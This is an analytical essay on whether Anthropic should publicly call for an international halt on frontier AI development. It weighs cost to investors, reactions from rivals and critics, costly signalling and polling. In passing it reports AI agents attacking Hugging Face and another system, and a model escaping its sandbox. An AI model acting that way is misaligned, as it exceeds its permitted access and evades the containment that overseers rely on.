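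Critics argue that Anthropic's leaders have sped up the race far more than they have restrained it. They can cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic credits members of its founding team with working out the scaling laws, which showed that AI improves predictably with more computation and data, and with leading the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Those results encouraged other companies to build ever larger models, which helped make a rapid transformation of society more likely. Anthropic wrote in the same document that it might prefer this transformation to take centuries instead of years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

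They could answer that somebody else would soon have discovered the scaling laws, and that Anthropic has kept most of its capabilities research private. Nobody can measure how much later the race would have started without them. Mowshowitz thinks that more recently the company has sometimes done the right thing against its own interests and sometimes hasn't, and that at other times circumstances have forced its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. That record doesn't justify assuming bad faith, but it isn't strong enough for the public to rely on an unwritten test for stopping.

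### What financial interest explains

Anthropic would lose a great deal of money from a halt, and so would the employees and investors who own its shares. This could explain why its leaders find the arguments against a halt persuasive, and why they weakened the promise to pause as the thresholds came closer. Money can have this effect without anyone lying, because people at an AI company judge uncertain evidence every day, and it is easy to favor the conclusion that lets everyone keep working.

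Amodei's financial interest in Anthropic doesn't show that his arguments are wrong. Whether China would agree to stop doesn't depend on what he owns. Alexander, who has no AI company to protect, also thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone. Readers can check Amodei's reasoning about chips, treaties or competition for themselves.

Amodei's motives matter more when he asks the public to trust his judgement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies can build AI safely. She also thinks Amodei would say they can 95% of the time if it were true, and 80% of the time even if it were false, because he has so much at stake. If he says they can, her estimate should rise only from 50% to about 54%. But if he says they can't, her estimate that they can't should rise from 50% to 80%.

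The promise to stop has the same problem, because it takes effect only when the people with the most to lose from stopping change their minds. Anthropic already bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. It could ask the same reviewers to judge whether the evidence meets a published test for stopping, and promise to accept their answer.

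## What public advocacy would have cost and achieved

Anthropic has never promised to call for an international halt, but calling for one might do a lot of good. Because the company has never tried this, the nearest evidence is how its rivals, investors and critics reacted to the weaker statements it made in June, September and November 2026.

The likely effects depend on whether Anthropic only asks governments to act, makes a conditional pledge, or stops alone. The estimates below are judgements.

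| | Calling for an international halt while still building | Conditional pledge | Stopping alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Small loss unless governments start to listen | Small loss while rivals seem unlikely to agree | Enormous loss |
| Staff | Some leave, and others find the company more attractive | Little change | Many move to rivals |
| Customers | Little change | Little change | Many leave as rivals' models improve |
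| Political access | Probably worse under Trump | Little change | Hard to predict |
| Lead over rivals | Anthropic keeps it | Anthropic keeps it unless everyone stops | Anthropic loses it within months |
| Beliefs about danger | Moderate effect | Weak effect | Strong effect, if Anthropic shows its evidence |
| Cover for politicians | Strong, because they can cite a leading developer | Some | Strong at first, weaker if nothing follows |
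| Pressure on rivals | They have to say whether they agree | They have to accept or refuse a specific offer | Their staff ask why they are continuing, but they gain customers |
| Signal to China | Modest, while Anthropic also wants a larger American lead | Modest, and stronger if it includes inspections | Clear about Anthropic, but not about the United States |

### What Anthropic would risk by asking for a halt

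A call for a halt would have been most awkward just before the share sale. Besides the public offering, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately from technology and chip companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). During a halt, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and Google would have to stop training its own frontier models. Some of these investors might have backed out if Amodei had asked governments in October to ban the next generation of Claude.

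He now has the money. Public shareholders also lack voting control, as Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) notes, so they can sell their shares but can't outvote the people who run the company. Anthropic may need to raise more money later because it has promised to buy large amounts of computing power over several years, but speaking out costs it less capital now than it did in October.

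The direct loss to shareholders would also depend on how much the advocacy raised the chance of a halt. The company was worth roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If a halt would halve that value, and Anthropic's advocacy made a halt one percentage point more likely, the shares should fall by about half a percent, or $8 billion. If the advocacy changed nobody's mind, they should hardly fall at all, unless investors took it as a sign that Anthropic itself would slow down.

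Some staff would leave, particularly those who think a halt would deny sick people cures. Others might be more willing to stay, because they have enough money to care about something else. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, who writes that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees became millionaires through the share sale but worry more about what AI will do to people.

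The most important thing Anthropic would risk by calling for a pause is probably its influence in Washington, some of which it has already lost. Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'* reports that in February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against its systems making autonomous decisions to kill people in war. Anthropic came through this well, with revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, and in September it signed an accord with Trump at the White House.

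A call for an international halt could do more lasting damage. Trump rejects all global regulation of AI, so officials might stop listening to Anthropic about the tighter chip controls and safety law it wants. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to make a halt its only request, but a weaker reason to call a halt undesirable, since it could tell officials that it favours one and still spend most of its meetings on the law.

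### What a pledge or a stop would add

A conditional pledge would be cheaper. If investors thought there was a 5% chance that every other leading developer would agree to stop, and expected a mutual stop to halve Anthropic's market value, the pledge should reduce that value by about 2.5%, or $40 billion. The shares gained about $140 billion on 3 December. The loss might be even smaller, because a mutual stop would leave Anthropic near the top of the market.

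A pledge would also answer one of Anthropic's most persistent critics. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, said in September that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. He said demanding their preferred regulation first would look like "blackmail of the public", The Indian Express reports. Anthropic could reply with a list of the companies that would have to stop and the inspections it would accept, and Sacks would then have to ask the other companies why they had not agreed.

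Rivals who agree to slow down may be acting as a cartel under competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic Propose Slowing AI Development"). A company can safely announce the conditions under which it would welcome a government order to stop, but a private deal between chief executives would be riskier.

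Stopping alone would cost far more than either. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but it would still have to pay for computing power it had promised to buy, and rivals would soon offer its customers better models. In the short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, analysts expect the company to lose 50–70% of its value. At the price on 3 December, that would be $800 billion to $1.1 trillion. The percentages are invented, but they seem reasonable for a company whose investors are paying mostly for models it hasn't built yet.

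A company can also withdraw a request or a pledge without having fallen behind its competitors. If Anthropic instead stopped development for a year and then changed its mind, it would have to hire back its researchers and catch up.

### June: accusations of marketing

Critics attacked Anthropic as though it had called for a pause in June, which it had not. Abeba Birhane, who runs a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, called the company's warning a "clever marketing trick". She told the Irish Examiner that Anthropic was exaggerating its systems' autonomy, since people still check the code those systems write, and that blaming the technology helps its designers avoid responsibility. In the same article, Ian Dodson, who runs an education company, suggested that Anthropic was making the most of its reputation as the moral AI company after its quarrel with Trump.

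The timing made the accusation easier to believe. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic filed a draft for its share sale in early June and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, soon afterwards. A company about to ask investors for money has a reason to suggest that its technology will change the world.

But the same dates also fit a sincere warning, because Anthropic could see its models improving while it prepared to sell them and its shares. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary from June, sensibly points out that Amodei can be sincere and also benefit from rules that small competitors would struggle to follow, so the benefit alone doesn't settle his motives.

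Moderation has not protected him from Sacks either. In May 2025 Sacks said Anthropic had a habit of choosing the most sensational version of a legitimate concern. That October he accused it of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules to protect it from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about Sacks, recounts that by August 2026 he was comparing Anthropic's proposal for testing models to the DMV, the American driver-licensing offices notorious for queues. During this period Anthropic was asking for transparency and testing, which are much milder than a halt.

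The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. UA.News quotes him arguing that businesses usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and lose power as an issue becomes politically important. AI is now a very public issue. But critics got some new evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. One of its main lobbyists then promised changes, including to the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

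Anthropic therefore already suffers some of the reputational damage that calling for a halt would bring. Sacks and Birhane would presumably object to a real call too, but they already think Anthropic exaggerates. Advocacy might do more harm among people who now see Amodei as a moderate, such as officials who like his testing proposals but would find a ban alarming.

### September: support from rivals

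The response to *We Must Pace the Frontier* was much friendlier. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction and mentioned his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also supported independent auditors, but wanted open-source models to thrive and did not want a handful of companies in control.

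OpenAI's promise about evaluators is the best evidence that a statement by Anthropic can influence a competitor. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and matched Anthropic's commitment to them within hours. Anthropic had made that commitment without waiting for anyone else, so he was matching a promise, not just endorsing a recommendation.

Accepting evaluators doesn't require OpenAI to train fewer models, though, and the political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that they would be independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Banks accept inspectors because governments make them, and he sees little value in inspectors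 whom a company can send away. Even if he is right, an evaluator might report something important before leaving, but OpenAI may have agreed quickly partly because it was giving up so little.

Smaller companies were more suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name", because the market leaders wanted relief from competition rules while helping to set the standards for everyone else. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said a few laboratories could not solve AI safety behind closed doors, and asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. An international halt would not remove Gomez's objection, because Cohere would lose its chance to catch up if governments froze AI at its present level.

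On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He has reason for some satisfaction, since Trump had dismissed a slowdown two weeks earlier. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

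Judging by the accord, a modest request backed by competitors can get something from a hostile government. Anthropic would have been much less likely to get Trump's signature if it had asked for an international halt. If it had asked for both a halt and auditors, officials might have welcomed the auditors as a compromise, or they might have refused to meet Amodei at all. The events of September don't show which is more likely.

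### November: a delay and a rising share price

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence and letting companies raise the limit in stages after proving they had adequate safeguards. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control of it. But Altman and Brockman did not say what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

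OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence partly by its "perplexity", which shows how well it predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders would struggle to compare their figures. OpenAI therefore had a principle but no dependable way to apply it. Still, the two leading American developers had proposed limits on their own technology on the same day, which makes it easier for a politician to propose one.

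Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the claim that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had thought hard about controlling AI but had given hardly any thought to controlling the officials who would regulate it. This objection would be stronger against an international halt, which would give officials power over research as well as products.

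Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, and they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA. On the morning of the essay they rose about 7%. They closed at $106.45, up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

The rise in Anthropic's shares that day doesn't show that investors like delays. MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of the day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches, although very sceptical of the essay, admits that it can't separate the essay's effect from that of the index change. Brokers had also begun recommending the stock, and the shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day (EconoTimes, *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*, 2026),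 before anyone had read the essay.

Other AI companies' shares also rose that day. Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 7.4% without announcing any delay, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. But buying by index funds doesn't guarantee a gain. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 index in July, as The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports.

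Investors also had little new to react to. Anthropic had disclosed a training delay in its prospectus a month earlier, and the essay said that the company would keep developing AI. The share price is therefore some evidence that Anthropic can announce a short delay without frightening investors, but almost no evidence of how they would react to a halt with no end date. They might react differently even to a longer delay. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance warning that a delay continuing beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027.

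A slower race might save the companies money. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors could more easily see how a laboratory might become profitable if it didn't have to keep up. His argument applies to a slowdown that everyone joins. A company that slowed down alone would save money but lose customers.

### Why the effects are hard to separate

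Amodei published his September essay when the industry was already alarmed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and employees of the frontier companies published their open letter. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training after a model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September.

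Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that Altman had told his staff he might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. In his reply to Amodei, Altman mentioned that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He might have said much the same in September even if Amodei had written nothing.

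Alberto similarly says that others had already made people receptive to the essay. People were ready to believe Amodei because they had just read about real attacks and a resignation. The essay probably helped turn this concern into a specific commitment on evaluators, but people were concerned largely because of the attacks.

This sequence of events also can't show whether Anthropic was right to stay silent about a halt, because no one can know what would have followed a different essay that September. Anthropic's leaders may have missed the best moment to ask for a halt, when everyone was frightened, or they may have got the evaluators and the accord only because they asked for so little.

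During these events, public alarm made it easier for companies to agree with each other, but they agreed only on measures that somebody had already described in detail. Governments are more likely to consider a halt after another serious incident if a draft treaty and tested verification equipment are ready. Anthropic could help prepare both before it is willing to call for a halt itself.

### What a sacrifice could prove

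Some of Anthropic's critics think it should halt its own AI development because statements alone are too easy to ignore. The short story about an Anthropic pause imagines how this could work. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models and says that its safety techniques are inadequate. Technology shares fall, and the market loses more than $800 billion in two days. Politicians can no longer dismiss the danger without explaining why a company would give up a fortune over it. Eight members of Congress add their names to a bill to halt data centre construction, and five countries call for emergency negotiations.

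None of this happened, so the story shows only how its author expects people to react. But its reasoning is sound. An action is persuasive if someone who didn't believe in the danger would be very unlikely to take it. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is as dangerous as Anthropic claims. She thinks there is a 90% chance the company would publish a warning if the danger is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because warnings attract attention. Reading the warning should therefore raise her estimate only to about 27%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance the company would stop developing AI if the danger is real, and a 2% chance otherwise, seeing it stop should raise her estimate from 20% to about 79%.

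A call for a halt falls between the two. If Anthropic is certain that governments will refuse, it can ask for a halt at little risk, and the minister should be cautious about believing it. She should take the request more seriously if Anthropic accepts a loss to make it, for example by paying for a campaign against Trump's policy or opening its data centres to inspectors. A conditional pledge is also weak evidence, because the company may never have to keep it.

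The delays Anthropic has announced are a small signal. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), an online discussion of the November essay, pointed out that the company was making several sacrifices at once, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Karpf was less impressed by Amodei in September. He believed Amodei's concern was genuine but noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Postponing the share sale would have been a costly signal that required no treaty and no loss of research.

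Coxon's resignation is a real example on a smaller scale. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares that might have become extremely valuable two months later. That makes it hard to accuse him of marketing. But a minister cannot learn much from one researcher about what the rest of the company believes.

Even a large sacrifice could fail, and the story includes several ways it might. A commentator decides that Anthropic is trying to lock in its advantage through regulation. OpenAI praises Anthropic's conscience and offers jobs to its staff, some of whom start interviewing. Google DeepMind says politely that it has not seen the same problem. In reality, people might also suspect that Anthropic's next model had been a disappointment.

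A reader raised a deeper problem, which is that Anthropic in the story publishes almost none of the compelling evidence of danger that the company has always said it wants to produce. Giving up a trillion dollars would prove that the company's leaders are frightened, but not that they are right. Karpf would learn little from the sacrifice, because he already accepts that Amodei means what he says. Researchers at other laboratories would want to see the experiment that caused the alarm and repeat it.

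Anthropic could publish such evidence without stopping, and it would help any company or government considering a halt. Stopping would help mainly by drawing attention to the evidence. If Anthropic had nothing stronger to show than the misbehaviour already reported in 2026, it would give up a great deal by stopping and gain little besides attention.

### What the public would support

Politicians would find it easier to support a halt if voters wanted one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only about 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

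The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first. Amodei might accept a version of the second answer, depending on what counts as proof. The figure also doesn't measure how many people would still want their country to wait if China carried on. The survey predates the attacks of 2026, which may have made people more cautious.

Public support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause, and 69% said they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a similar question that year but mentioned experts who disagreed, and found about 51% in support and 25% opposed. The two surveys used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but people seem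 to care whether experts agree.

One reason to think Anthropic's position matters is that opponents of a halt can truthfully say that Dario Amodei, the head of the most safety-conscious large AI company, thinks it would be a mistake. If Amodei supported a halt, they would have to quote another expert, probably Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

General concern about AI is more common than support for any particular policy. Pew Research Center polling has found that only about 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI. But someone can worry about AI because of job losses or fake videos and have no opinion about superintelligence. Campaigners would still have to persuade these people that an international halt was the right response.

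### Whether it would have been better to speak earlier

In 2023 Anthropic had much less to lose. It was a small private company, and it could have signed the Future of Life Institute's letter without pausing development alone. A leading developer's signature would have made the letter harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders and competitors, and it might have prompted governments to start work on verification.

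But Anthropic also had less influence then, and little evidence. Amodei thought that year's models were too weak to be dangerous in the ways that worried him most. If he had demanded a halt and nothing had gone badly wrong by 2025, Sacks would have had a much better case that Anthropic exaggerates. People who call for drastic action too often are less likely to be believed when they have proof, and Tech Trenches already complains of hearing the same warnings since 2019.

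Anthropic could have avoided much of this by making a prediction instead of a demand. In 2023 it might have said that governments should prepare to halt development if AI agents ever attacked outside computer systems without instructions. Anthropic would have lost no credibility while nothing happened, and the attack on Hugging Face would have made it look prescient. Critics can call a vague warning alarmist in a quiet year, and nobody can say exactly when it has come true.

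Anthropic had another chance to call publicly for a halt in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Amodei did not sign. By then Anthropic was influential enough for its signature to attract attention, and the share sale was still a year away. But the White House was already suspicious of the company, and the most alarming incidents had not yet happened. Amodei's signature might have made little difference at the time but given him more authority when he asked for a slowdown in 2026.

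Amodei would answer that he had no reason to sign because he didn't want a prohibition. That is an honest reason, and it matters more than timing. Timing is relevant to people at Anthropic who would welcome an international halt but are waiting for the idea to become respectable. By December 2026, they could point to real incidents and to rivals who had accepted the need for limits. Lotz also reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. Legislators drafting those restrictions would find a leading developer's support more useful now than after they have decided what is realistic.
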